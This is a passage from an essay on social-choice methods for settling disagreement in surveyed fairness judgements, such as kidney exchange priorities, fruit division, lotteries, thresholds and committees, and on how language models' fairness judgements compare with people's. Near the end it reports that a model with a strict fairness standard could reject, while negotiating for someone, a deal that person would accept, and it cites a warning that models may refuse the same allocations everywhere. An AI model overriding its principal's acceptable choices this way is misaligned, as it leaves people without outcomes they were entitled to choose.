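The fruit answers suggest that people don't follow the product as a general principle. In the first needs question, maximizing either the sum or the product gives Jones all 12 grapefruit, and only 2% of respondents chose that division. The product also depends on what counts as zero. If getting no fruit counts as zero, giving Jones 12 grapefruit produces the largest product in the first tastes question, 1,200 × 600. If the starting point is an equal split, worth 600 to each man, only gains above 600 count. Nine grapefruit then gives 300 × 150 = 45,000, eight gives 200 × 200 = 40,000, and 12 gives zero because Smith gains nothing. Designers who adopt the Nash product still have to choose the starting point, and here that choice decides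 between 12 and nine, two of the most popular answers.

The wording of the question may matter as well, because people can accept something as the best available compromise without thinking it right. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked participants about the morality of outcomes that Nash's bargaining theory recommends. More than 80% considered the outcome immoral in one scenario, and a plurality did in another.

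Moore and colleagues put the same scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of how to calculate the sum or the product. The answers from a June 2023 version of GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people's did. But when both rules gave the same answer, GPT-4 picked it no more often than chance in the main set of scenarios, unless it was given only the description of the product. It beat chance in every condition when the values came from the whole range. Claude 3 behaved similarly, and smaller models were closer to chance. GPT-4's results therefore did not show that it judged compromises as people do. These models are now several generations old.

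Moore and colleagues converted three existing data sets into a suitable form and found that sum and product rarely gave different answers. The two rules disagreed in 89 of 12,600 Moral Machine cases (0.7%), three of 291 cases from a study of differences in annotators' judgements (1%), and 1,521 of 98,694 cases from a project that lists the values bearing on everyday dilemmas (1.5%). They warn that these figures are rough and depend heavily on how the numbers are set up. Still, designers can run several rules on each case and debate the choice of rule only where the results differ.

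### Voting with models of people

An automated system can't poll people about every new case, so Noothigattu and colleagues proposed predicting their votes instead, an idea that Conitzer and others had raised in a position paper. They would fit a model to each person's answers and combine the models into one model of society. When a self-driving car faced an unavoidable crash, its software would use the combined model to predict how people would rank the possible outcomes, then apply a voting rule to choose one.

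They also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in their combined model. In that model, each option has an average value, and people's rankings differ only because of random variation that is independent and similar for every option. The option with the highest average then wins, or ties for first place, under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in somebody's ranking. Plurality, Borda and Copeland's rule all meet these conditions. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion, that many rules satisfy its efficiency conditions in models of this kind, although few do in the classical setting.

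The fruit answers don't fit such a model if people rank divisions by closeness to their own answer. Under the model, the option with the most first places can't lose a head-to-head vote, but 12 has the most first places and loses to 9. The voting rules agree in the theorem because the combined model treats disagreement as random variation around a shared average, although respondents may belong to separate camps. Designers who combine the individual models this way have already made most of the choice of rule before any vote takes place.

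A more recent proposal lets the public influence many more decisions. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want collective input on whether to build a system at all, which data to train it on, what it should optimise and whether it is good enough to release. They also treat the finished system as a voting rule. It takes in a request and the stated preferences of everyone with a stake, and its response is the result of the vote.

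This lets an auditor test a system against the standards that social choice theorists apply to voting rules. One standard is that nobody should get a worse result by taking part. The auditor could run a kidney-matching algorithm with and without the answers from dialysis patients, and count how often those patients would prefer the result that left their answers out. Another test compares the system's response with the one it would give if it ignored everybody's preferences. If everyone prefers the second response, the aggregation is faulty. Bachmann and colleagues propose these tests but don't report trying them on a real system.

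They also want fairness over time, which single votes don't provide. If 60% of people always favour the younger patient and a majority vote settles each tie separately, the other 40% lose every time. Under a common standard of proportionality, a group of 40% of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least 40% of the decisions.

### Answering strategically

People may have a reason to misreport once they know that their answers will decide something. In the first tastes question, those who chose nine could vote for eight instead under plurality. Eight would then beat 12 by 52 to 35, a result they would prefer. Under Borda, those who chose eight could make it win by pretending to rank nine last.

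In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that when at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, every voting rule that doesn't use chance either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences.

The median avoids the problem when opinion is single-peaked. Suppose each respondent names a number of grapefruit and Jones gets the median, nine. Someone who wants eight gains nothing by saying two, because both numbers are below nine and give the same median. Someone who wants 12 could change the median only by naming a number below nine, which would lower it. The average is much easier to manipulate. It is 9.7 here, but it would drop to 7.9 if everyone who wanted eight said two. Bachmann and colleagues suggest medians for setting numerical requirements, such as how accurate a system must be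 before its release.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, for decisions that can't be arranged along a line, holding a separate vote on each one can work. If each decision has only two options, and each person's model votes for the one that person prefers, nobody can gain by misreporting their values. However, the votes don't reflect how strongly people prefer an option.

Strategic answers are probably rare in most of the surveys run so far. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's applicants had no stake in the fruit, didn't know how others would answer and had no reason to expect a vote. Food charities in a project like WeBuildAI, however, know what their answers are for and can gain from them.

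Recipients can also misstate the facts. To apply the rules that Yaari and Bar-Hillel studied, someone has to know how much each man benefits from each fruit, and much of that information has to come from the men themselves. Yaari and Bar-Hillel note that rules under which purely selfish people do best by being honest are extremely rare and have other faults, so they limited their study to recipients who regard telling the truth as a moral duty. A hospital can check a patient's age and blood tests, but it has to rely more on what the patient says about drinking.

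### Choosing the rule

Every voting rule favours some people over others, so choosing one is a value judgement, and people may disagree about it as much as about the original question. Voting on the rule would not settle this, because someone would first have to choose how to count that vote.

The fruit answers show that this regress can leave the choice unsettled, because each voting rule can select itself. Suppose respondents must choose between plurality, instant-runoff voting and majority comparisons, and they already know that these rules would give Jones 12, eight and nine grapefruit respectively. Each person backs the rule that gives the result they like best, so 35% want plurality, 32% want instant-runoff voting and 24% want majority comparisons. Under plurality, plurality wins. Instant-runoff voting eliminates majority comparisons and then selects itself by 56% to 35%. Majority comparisons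 also select themselves, because that option beats each of the other two head-to-head.

People may be more willing to compromise about a procedure when they don't know what it will decide. A 2022 survey by Hobbhahn and Landgrebe offers some evidence that many would accept such a procedure even if it decided against them. They surveyed about 1,000 American online workers on moral questions and ways of settling them. The workers disagreed sharply on some questions. For example, about 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief in the next ten years.

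Hobbhahn and Landgrebe then asked whether a good social policy is one that results from democracy, world-class experts, maximising happiness, maximising consent, friends and family, long reflection or a debate between well-intentioned experts. On average, respondents viewed all seven favourably. Support rose when they imagined a future society of highly intelligent, educated and well-meaning people. It fell when they imagined that the procedure had reached the opposite of their own view, and fell further when that view was about abortion. Even then, average support stayed positive for all but friends and family.

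Hobbhahn and Landgrebe call this mild evidence, which seems right. People tend to agree with whatever statement a survey offers them. Most respondents expected each procedure to move towards their own views, and those who expected this of a procedure were more likely to support it, although the correlations were below 0.5. The sample wasn't nationally representative, nobody was asked about AI, and the test about losing concerned an idealised future rather than existing institutions. Respondents also approved of several procedures that could easily give different answers. Democracy was the most popular choice when they had to name a favourite, but "democracy" covers plurality, Borda and majority comparisons.

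Researchers who propose technical solutions tend to leave others to decide which answer should win. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that whoever sets the weights and minimum levels in their method gains power. They treat who should set them as a question of governance and do not address it. Bachmann and colleagues want the weights of different groups set democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advice, but someone would still have to decide who sits on the council and how it votes.

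The objection is correct that no neutral starting point exists, but that doesn't make every choice of rule equally arbitrary. Designers can't avoid having a rule, because a system that pools answers into one score already applies one. But they can reject rules that fail very weak requirements, such as respecting a unanimous preference. They can also fix the rule before anyone knows which cases it will decide, which makes it harder for people to pick a rule for the results they want. The chain of decisions about how to decide can end with a body whose authority people already accept, as American transplant policy ends with OPTN and its committees, even though nobody has proved that such a body uses the best possible rule.

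There is a good case for using the median for the grapefruit. It needs only one number from each person, gives people no reason to misreport if their preferences are single-peaked, and picks a division that beats the others in head-to-head votes. The most common answer would still lose, and designers would owe the respondents who chose it an explanation.

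## When should the system randomise, hold back or hand the case over?

A fixed rule for breaking ties disappoints the same people every time. The first kidney study's algorithm always favours young heavy drinkers over old people who hardly drink, so the roughly 40% of respondents who disagree are always overruled and, more seriously, the older patients lose every such tie. A system could instead choose at random, follow the survey only where respondents agree, pass the case to a person, or ask respondents again after they have discussed it.

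### Drawing priorities at random

*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) changes the algorithm so that minority views sometimes prevail. The new model scores a patient by adding up weights for being 30, rarely drinking and having no other major illness, plus a random error. Freedman assumes that these weights vary from person to person and follow a normal distribution. Freedman estimated the distribution from the answers in the first study, assuming that each respondent used the same weights for every answer.

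When a new patient–donor pair joins the exchange, the algorithm draws a set of weights from the distribution and uses them to score every patient who could receive that donor's kidney. The weights don't represent the donor's own opinions. As in the first study, the scores only break ties between the largest possible matchings.

Freedman compared three versions of the algorithm in 50 simulated runs each, each covering five years of daily matching. For each transplant, she recorded where the patient's profile ranked, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst), under the weights drawn for the donor's pair.

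| Version | Median of the average ranks |
|---|---|
| All patients count equally | 4.06 |
| Fixed scores from the first study | 3.66 |
| Weights drawn at random | 3.24 |

All three versions matched about 62% of patients. With fixed scores, patients with the most popular profile almost always got a kidney. Random draws still favoured the popular profiles, but less strongly.

The ranks are weak evidence that random draws satisfy people better, because Freedman grades all three versions by the same drawn weights that only the third version uses to choose patients. Grading the decisions by the answers of respondents left out of the fitting would have been a fairer test.

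Random draws could well come last on such a test. Suppose 60% of people favour the younger of two patients. If the system always picks the younger one, a randomly chosen person agrees with its decision 60% of the time. If it picks the younger patient 60% of the time and the older one 40% of the time, that falls to 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Following the majority always pleases at least as many people per decision as a lottery does, so a lottery has to be justified on other grounds.

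The best argument for a lottery is that, over many ties, a 40% minority gets its way about 40% of the time, and an older patient has a real chance of a kidney instead of none. If the system draws one actual respondent and follows that person's answer, nobody gains by misreporting, because an answer matters only when it decides the case. Freedman's method lacks this guarantee because it draws from a fitted distribution, which exaggerated answers can shift.

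A lottery also reproduces answers that nobody should want to follow. The scores from the first study imply that about 9% of respondents would choose a heavy drinker over an otherwise identical patient who hardly drinks. Some may have a reason, but others probably answered carelessly, and a system that draws from all the answers would sometimes act on their mistakes. Designers can reduce this problem by using the lottery only when respondents are split and by ruling out unacceptable reasons beforehand.

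### Are like patients treated alike?

Two patients with the same age, habits and health can receive different scores under Freedman's method, because their possible donors have different weights. Even when both patients could receive the same donor's kidney, each gets a separate random error.

A more surprising problem arises in the pool of three pairs, where the type-A patient can swap with a type-B patient aged either 30 or 70. The algorithm scores a swap by adding the two recipients' scores, so the total includes the type-A patient's score under the weights drawn for the other pair. The scores in the table are invented.

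| Swap with | Score of the type-B patient | Score of the type-A patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 30 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Patient aged 70 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The weights that compare the two type-B patients favour the younger one, but the older one gets the kidney. This is because the tie-break depends on the type-A patient, who would get a kidney in either swap. A patient's chance of winning therefore needn't match the share of people who favour that patient, which undermines the main argument for the lottery.

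Designers could avoid this by drawing one set of weights for each day's matching, applying it to everyone in the pool and leaving out the random errors. Patients with the same profile would then have the same score on the same day. They might still fare differently on different days, and people disagree about whether that is unfair. Some think such patients are treated alike if they have the same chance, as in a lottery. Others think a hospital that turns a patient away owes them a better reason than the result of that day's draw.

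Drawing lots is easiest to defend when the claims are equal. When respondents disagree, most may still think that one patient has the stronger claim, and a lottery will sometimes choose the other patient. One defence is that a reason for giving priority is too contested to settle every case if 40% of people reject it. This defence seems more convincing at 55–45 than at 90–10, so the size of the split should affect whether the system uses a lottery at all.

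### Lotteries that follow majorities

A different kind of lottery, the maximal lottery, uses chance only when majority rule produces no winner. Halpern and colleagues define it as a set of probabilities that no single option or other lottery can beat on average. They compare two options by the majority margin, the percentage who prefer the first minus the percentage who prefer the second.

In the possible cycle from the first tastes question, giving Jones 12 grapefruit beats giving him eight by 27 points, eight beats nine by 43, and nine beats 12 by 21. In a cycle of three options, the probability of choosing each option is proportional to the margin between the other two.

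| Grapefruit for Jones | Margin between the other two | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 43 (eight over nine) | 47% |
| 9 | 27 (12 over eight) | 30% |
| 8 | 21 (nine over 12) | 23% |

Suppose somebody proposes always giving Jones 12. The lottery gives him nine 27/91 of the time, which beats 12 by 21 points, and eight 21/91 of the time, which loses to 12 by 27 points. These cancel out, and the rest of the time the lottery also gives him 12, so the average margin is zero. It is also zero against always giving him eight or always giving him nine, so no majority can object that a fixed division would do better on average.

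If one option beats every other, a maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. When opinion on the grapefruit is single-peaked, Jones gets nine every time, whereas drawing a respondent at random would give him nine only 24% of the time. With two kidney patients there can be no cycle, so a maximal lottery always picks the majority's choice, even if the split is 51–49. It avoids an arbitrary choice within a cycle but doesn't help a minority that loses every tie.

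### Acting only where people agree

A more cautious system follows the survey when agreement passes a threshold and otherwise uses a default that doesn't depend on respondents' contested values. Its main attraction is that it doesn't impose a narrow majority's view on everyone else. The threshold greatly affects how often the system follows the survey. The table applies several thresholds to the 28 pairs of patient profiles in the first kidney study, using the agreement predicted by the study's scores.

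| Agreement required | Pairs decided by the survey | Pairs left to the default |
|---|---|---|
| Any majority | 28 | 0 |
| 70% | 23 | 5 |
| 75% | 21 | 7 |
| 85% | 16 | 12 |
| 95% | 8 | 20 |

At a threshold of 70% predicted agreement, the only cases the survey leaves unsettled are ones where the attributes favour different patients. At 75%, it also leaves unsettled the choice between two young heavy drinkers when one has had cancer and the other is healthy, because predicted agreement is 74%. At 95%, a difference in drinking alone no longer settles the choice between two otherwise identical young patients. A designer who sets the threshold this high is mostly choosing to use the default instead of the survey.

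No default is neutral. A coin flip gives both patients the same chance, which is incompatible with the view that age or drinking should matter. Choosing whoever has waited longest favours people who joined the list early, perhaps because they had better access to doctors. Leaving the choice to the solver's internal details favours patients for reasons nobody has examined. Still, a default can be easier to justify than a narrow majority if designers publish it in advance and explain it. They can also ask respondents which default they would accept.

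Thresholds become awkward when more than two patients compete. Suppose one kidney could go to a young patient who hardly drinks but has had cancer, a healthy young heavy drinker, or a healthy old person who hardly drinks. At a threshold of 75%, enough respondents agree to rank the first patient above the old patient (77%), but not to decide either of the other comparisons (70% and 60%). A lottery among all three might give the kidney to the old patient, despite the consensus that the first patient should come before them. If the system excludes the old patient before the lottery, the heavy drinker has an even chance of the kidney and the old patient has none, although respondents were close to evenly split between those two.

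### Agreement that depends on the answer options

A survey can also create a consensus by giving people no way to say they are undecided. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave two groups of online participants the same 15 choices between kidney patients, who differed in age, drinking and number of child dependants. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could flip a coin instead and did so in 30% of their answers.

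On one question, people who had to choose between two patients split 54 to 6. In the group that could also choose a coin flip, 35 people did so, 22 chose the patient the first group had favoured and five chose the other. Under a 75% threshold, the case would count as settled in the first survey but not in the second.

In the group forced to choose a patient, 11 of the 15 questions pass the 75% threshold. In the group allowed to flip a coin, only three pass if coin flips count as answers, but all 15 pass if the designers count only people who chose a patient. How designers treat indecision can therefore matter more than whether they set the threshold at 70% or 85%.

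Neither splitting coin flips evenly between the two patients nor discarding them reproduces the forced answers. The majority's patient received 83% of the votes when respondents had to choose, compared with 77% when coin flips were split and 89% when they were discarded. McElfresh and colleagues report that both differences are statistically significant. Their test may overstate the certainty because it appears to treat each person's 15 answers as independent, but the fall from 54 supporters to 22 on a single question is hard to attribute to chance.

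McElfresh and colleagues also describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly pick the one who drinks less, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. An algorithm trained on forced choices would always give the lighter drinker priority, because of a difference that most people don't want to decide the matter.

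### Consent and the size of the opposition

Even an accurate measure of agreement does not show whether the people who object have anything in common. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study how to determine which options, if any, a society consents to when each person ranks the options and marks the acceptable ones. They prove that a fixed approval threshold is the only kind of rule that assesses each option independently of the others, treats all voters and options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining approval.

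However, judging each option separately can overlook strong opposition from a united minority. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve of a priority policy and 40 do not. The 40 might dislike it for unrelated reasons, or they might be a united group for whom it is one of the worst policies available. A majority threshold accepts the policy in both cases.

To protect united minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt a veto rule from the economist Hervé Moulin. Under the simplest version, 40 people out of 100 can block an option if none of them approves of it and they all agree that more than 60% of the options are better. A group of 10 would have to agree that more than 90% are better. A small group can therefore block an option only if all its members rank it near the bottom.

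This veto alone can let through options that hardly anyone approves of, if the objectors don't agree on what would be better. A second version compares the number of objectors with the number of supporters. In the example, 40 objectors against 60 supporters count as two-thirds, so they only need to agree that more than a third of the options are better. This version also guarantees that every accepted option has majority approval, and it gives small groups only slightly more power than the first version does.

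Dong and colleagues tested the rules on 60 sets of 100 simulated kidney recipients, using the priorities of 301 survey respondents. In 37 sets, a majority threshold accepted at least one recipient whom a minority could have blocked under the simplest veto. But in a typical set, the veto by itself accepted a recipient whom only 8% of respondents approved of.

This shows that the rules can give different results on realistic priorities, but nobody in the kidney survey said what they would consent to. The researchers assumed that people approve of any recipient with a positive score. They also generated the recipients' features at random, so the figure of 37 is weak evidence of how often the problem would arise in a hospital. A system that finds several acceptable options still has to choose one, and a system that finds none needs a default.

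### Handing the case to a person

An exchange could send every case below the threshold to a doctor or committee. A person can consider facts that the survey left out, give the patients a reason and answer for the decision. The food charity's dispatchers already work roughly this way, since they make the final choice themselves.

However, if the person who takes over the case decides by personal opinion, the result may be just a less visible lottery. If 60% of the population favours the younger patient, a decision-maker picked at random from that population has a 60% chance of favouring the younger patient. That is the same as drawing a survey respondent at random, except that patients don't know their chances. A committee of five people picked at random and voting independently would choose the younger patient by majority vote 68% of the time, so the result would still depend heavily on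 who was on it.

Real committees are not random samples either. About two-thirds of the people in the American kidney-weighting exercise worked at transplant hospitals, and a committee of doctors may be less representative than the survey it replaces. This matters a great deal if the members only decide how much drinking should count, because a larger group has already answered that question in the survey, but less if they add expertise, for instance by establishing that one patient's cancer is unlikely to return.

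The person may also be as undecided as the respondents were. *Who Gets the Kidney?*, which puts kidney dilemmas to language models, notes that disagreement and hesitation are pervasive in studies of people, even under controlled conditions. To find out why people hesitate, McElfresh and colleagues ran a second survey with 40 comparisons per participant and fitted several models to the answers of the 106 who chose a coin flip at least once. For 29 of them, the best model was one in which people flip a coin when the patients seem nearly equal. For 22, it was one in which people flip a coin when both patients have strong claims, and for 30 it was a neural network, which didn't explain why they hesitated.

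These reasons call for different responses. Someone who thinks the patients are equal should be content with a coin flip, while someone who feels unqualified may prefer a doctor to decide. The survey offered only the coin flip, so it doesn't show how many people would hand the case over if they could. The models were also fitted to 20 answers from each person, which is a rather weak basis for saying why any particular person hesitated.

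Delay is another drawback of handing cases to a committee. A committee can't meet in the few hours for which a donated heart remains usable. Kidney exchanges have more time, but patients can die and pairs can leave the pool while a committee deliberates. Suppose patients waiting for a transplant have a 6% chance of dying within a year. A one-week delay then carries about a 0.12% risk of death, or roughly one death for every 800 delayed transplants. Whether the delay is justified depends on how much better the committee's decisions are, and none of the kidney studies measured this.

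Committees can avoid most of the delay by considering types of case in advance. At a threshold of 75%, the first kidney study leaves seven pairs of profiles undecided, and a committee could discuss all seven before any patient is waiting. It could then publish its reasons and treat similar patients consistently. Decisions made this way don't take account of each patient's circumstances, so the committee should still review cases with important facts that the profiles leave out.

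### Discussing the case and asking again

Surveys usually record what people think before they have heard anyone disagree with them. Designers could bring respondents together, give them expert advice and let them argue before they answer again. This is most promising when the disagreement comes from a misunderstanding. Suppose 60 people favour patient A and 40 favour patient B, and half of B's supporters wrongly believe that A's cancer is likely to return. If a doctor corrects them and they change their answers, support for A rises to 80%, which passes a 75% threshold. Expert advice may not change any answers if respondents disagree about values.

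Some experiments suggest that people can also agree on principles. In the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked small groups of students to discuss and agree on a principle for distributing income. Most groups chose to make average income as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. But because the groups had been told to agree, some members may have done so without changing their minds. People who share a principle can also disagree about how to apply it, for example about how high the guaranteed minimum should be.

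The kidney surveys don't show whether discussion would narrow disagreement about patients, because respondents answered alone. Reasoning aloud did change some interviewees' minds, but it could increase disagreement as well as reduce it, for example when a respondent finds a good reason for a minority view. Agreement after a discussion may also reflect who spoke most confidently. Designers can check for this by having several groups discuss the same case separately and collecting private answers before and after.

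Discussion and voting can be combined. Dong and colleagues mention a proposal by Kyi and others for assemblies whose members discuss and negotiate what to consent to, while facilitators help them reach a result that most accept. Dong and colleagues suggest using formal aggregation rules if disagreement remains. That seems sensible, since even a group that expects to settle everything by discussion needs a procedure in case it can't.

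Asking again is also useful when opinion changes over the years. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes a way to do this without repeating the full survey. Developers first learn a few basic scoring functions from a large survey and model each person by how much weight they give to each function. A "jury" of these models then votes on a system's possible decisions. Later, new people answer a small selection of the original questions, and the developers fit weights for them and add their models to the jury without relearning the functions.

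Freedman tested the method on simulated people with values meant to resemble those of different centuries, so it is unclear how well it would follow real changes in opinion. Changing the weights can't represent a new concern that doesn't fit the original functions, such as an objection to a kind of discrimination that nobody had noticed. Keeping a system's values up to date also doesn't necessarily make people agree. The jury can be as divided as the population, and Freedman found that its membership and the voting rule could substantially affect the outcome.

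### Hedging under moral uncertainty

Some philosophers ask what one person should do when unsure which moral view is right. One common proposal is to estimate how good each option would be under each moral view, multiply each estimate by the probability that the view is correct, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. A split survey poses a similar problem, but a 60–40 split does not by itself mean there is a 60% chance that the majority is right.

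Suppose a designer is 60% confident that age matters more than drinking and 40% confident that drinking matters more. Choosing the young heavy drinker is better by one unit if the first view is right, and choosing the old light drinker is better by two if the second is right. The expected advantage is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the young patient and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the old one, so the designer should choose the old patient even though they think the young one probably has the better claim.

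This approach takes account of how much is at stake, which a majority vote ignores, but the designer has to compare units between moral views. That is at least as hard as comparing strength of feeling between respondents. The probabilities are also difficult to get from a survey, because the share of respondents who give an answer is not the probability that they are right. By the jury theorem, a 60–40 split among 100 independent respondents, each with a 60% chance of being right, would make the majority's answer over 3,000 times as likely to be correct as the alternative. If the respondents share a bias, the same split might be almost no evidence.

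Hedging of this kind can favour a compromise when the good is divisible, since an intermediate split may be tolerable on every view, and it can favour waiting for more evidence when delay would do little harm. But it gives no reason to hold a lottery for a kidney. A fair coin flip between the two patients scores 0.7, halfway between 0.6 and 0.8, and no mixture of two options can score higher than the better one. Uncertainty about who has the better claim therefore isn't enough to justify a lottery, and someone who wants one needs to argue that each patient is owed a chance.

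## Do current language models share surveyed fairness judgements?

If a charity worker asks a chatbot which of two families should get the last food parcel, it will probably recommend one, although its developers never surveyed anyone about food parcels. The tendencies the language model picked up in training then serve as its values. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, warn that if many systems share one fairness rule, they may refuse the same allocations everywhere. Researchers can identify a model's tendencies by asking it questions that people have already answered.

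### Choosing between kidney patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* compares people's answers with those of nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The human answers came from the kidney surveys by McElfresh, Freedman and Boerstler and their colleagues.

In the first test, each model answered 14 of McElfresh and colleagues' comparisons 60 times. Nine of the comparisons varied only the patients' age, drinking or number of dependants. The models' choices mostly matched the human majority's on age and drinking, but not on dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a patient with one dependant over a patient with two in 92% of its answers when both were 32-year-old non-drinkers. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models chose the patient with more dependants when nothing else differed, but their choices differed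 from the human majority's when age and drinking also varied.

The models' choices about dependants were also sensitive to the order of the patients and questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its choice of patient in five of the 14 comparisons when the researchers described patient B first, and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its choice in up to six when they shuffled the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices never changed, and almost all the changes in the other models involved dependants.

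The second test used the 28 pairs from Freedman and colleagues' survey, with 30 runs of each model. Every model agreed with people on which two profiles ranked highest and which two ranked lowest. Among the profiles in between, people gave age priority over drinking, while many models did the reverse. Only two Gemini models reproduced the whole human order.

Several models chose by a single attribute. Both DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose the lighter drinker. People made trade-offs between attributes, for example by ranking a healthy old person who hardly drinks above a young heavy drinker who has had cancer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when they had access to their earlier answers and age first when they did not, so it is doubtful that either model has a settled priority that a designer could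 rely on.

In the third test, which used Boerstler and colleagues' questions, the models' choices closely matched people's when one patient was better in every respect. But on several controversial pairs, most models favoured the patient most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and to working hours after the transplant, and less weight to waiting time and obesity.

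### Dividing goods

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro on ten problems from a questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe (2007). In most of the problems, the human respondents had acted as impartial arbiters. They could give each item to one person or to no one, and three problems also included money to divide. Each model answered every problem 100 times.

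Different ideas of fairness conflict in these problems. In an example from Hosseini and Khanna, one person values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 3 | Item 1 | 35, 35 | Equal benefits |
| Item 1 | Item 2 | 45, 40 | Envy-free: neither prefers the other's share |
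| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 45, 65 | The worst-off person does best |
| Items 1 and 3 | Item 2 | 80, 40 | Largest total |

People often chose the division with the smallest gap between benefits, but the models rarely did unless it was also envy-free. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave envy-free divisions in 51.1% of its answers, compared with 43.8% for people. People also often used the money to reduce inequality, but GPT-4o was the only model that did.

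The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a list of divisions to choose from. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then consistently picked the most equal one. Finding such a division takes some calculation, so the first version of the test may have measured the models' arithmetic as much as their values. When not explicitly asked to be fair, the models tended to maximise the total benefit, so a user who only asks how to divide something may get a utilitarian answer without knowing it.

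Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, found a similar tendency even when they asked the models for fairness. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tens of thousands of randomly generated problems, along with 4,835 real ones from the website Spliddit. On average, the models achieved 92% to 94% of the largest possible total benefit.

The models did much worse on a weak test of envy, which gives a score of 100% if nobody prefers another person's share, minus one item, to their own. GPT-4o averaged 35%, Claude 36% and Gemini 17%. An algorithm that maximises the Nash product scored 100% and achieved 86% of the largest possible total benefit. Compared with the algorithm, the models therefore gained six to eight percentage points in total benefit but lost most of the protection against envy.

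Cookson and colleagues had no human respondents, so their study can't show whether people would make the same trade-off. Briefly describing the setting, by calling the goods heirlooms and the recipients siblings, hardly changed the models' answers. Defining the envy test as a pure mathematics problem, without mentioning fairness, helped GPT-4o and Gemini to satisfy it, though Claude still prioritised the total. But designers who can state a rule that precisely can usually implement it in an ordinary algorithm instead.

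### Results for a newer model

Most of these models are several generations old. Han and colleagues included a more recent one, GPT-5.6-Terra, in a study published in September 2026. Each model played one of four pirates sharing a treasure and judged the share it received. The researchers matched every run to one of 150 people who had answered the same ten questions for *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025).

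Some questions were about whether the share was acceptable, and others were about whether the pirate wanted to keep it or swap with someone else. The researchers counted keeping the share as accepting it. The table gives the results as percentages for people and four of the models.

| Respondent | Called the share acceptable | Kept the share | Gave the same answer as the matched person | Gave the most common human answer |
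|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 31 | | |
| Phi-4 14B | 63 | 26 | 67 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25 | 46 | 55 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 26 | 60 | 69 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30 | 26 | 61 | 68 |

GPT-5.6-Terra's fairness judgements were no closer to people's than those of Phi-4, a much smaller and older model. The models also had a higher standard for an acceptable share than people did. A strict standard can be a problem because indivisible goods often can't be shared out without leaving someone envious. A model that negotiates for someone could reject a deal that the person would have accepted.

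Models and people also differed in generosity. When a swap would leave neither pirate worse off, every model accepted it more than 80% of the time, while people accepted it less than half the time. A substantial fraction of people accepted swaps that left them worse off but helped someone else, which most models never did.

These are judgements about one's own share, so they are weak evidence of how GPT-5.6-Terra would choose between two kidney patients. The kidney tests include no model newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the two studies in which models divided goods for others used models from 2024. The finding that GPT-4 favoured the Nash product even more strongly than people did also concerns an older model. More capable models may calculate fair divisions better, but the pirate results suggest that capability alone won't bring their judgements closer to people's.

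### Matching the majority and matching the spread

In Yaari and Bar-Hillel's inheritance question, 52% of respondents divided the estate evenly between the brothers and 48% unevenly. The table compares three imaginary models that answer this question many times.

| The model's answers | Gives the majority's answer | Agrees with a randomly chosen respondent | Error in the share choosing "even" |
|---|---|---|---|
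| Always even | Always | 52% | 48 points |
| Always uneven | Never | 48% | 52 points |
| Even 52% of the time | 52% of the time | 50% | None |

A test that checks only for the majority's answer gives the first model full marks and the second none, although the two models agree with nearly the same number of people. Neither model's answers show that people disagreed. The third model reproduces the split exactly, but it scores slightly worse than the first when researchers compare its answers with individuals' answers, just as a lottery pleases fewer people per decision than following the majority.

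The kind of match designers need depends on what the model is for. If it makes the decisions, a consistent answer may be better, since a model that answered "even" 52% of the time would be deciding by chance when nobody had chosen that method. A model meant to show what people think has to reproduce the spread of their answers.

The models in the kidney study varied less in their answers than people did. Across the 14 comparisons, 17.3% of people's answers went against the most common human choice, while 0.2% to 6.2% of a model's answers, depending on the model, went against its own most common choice. Asking one model 60 times is therefore a poor substitute for asking 60 people. An individual person would also repeat most answers, so this doesn't make the models more rigid than an individual.

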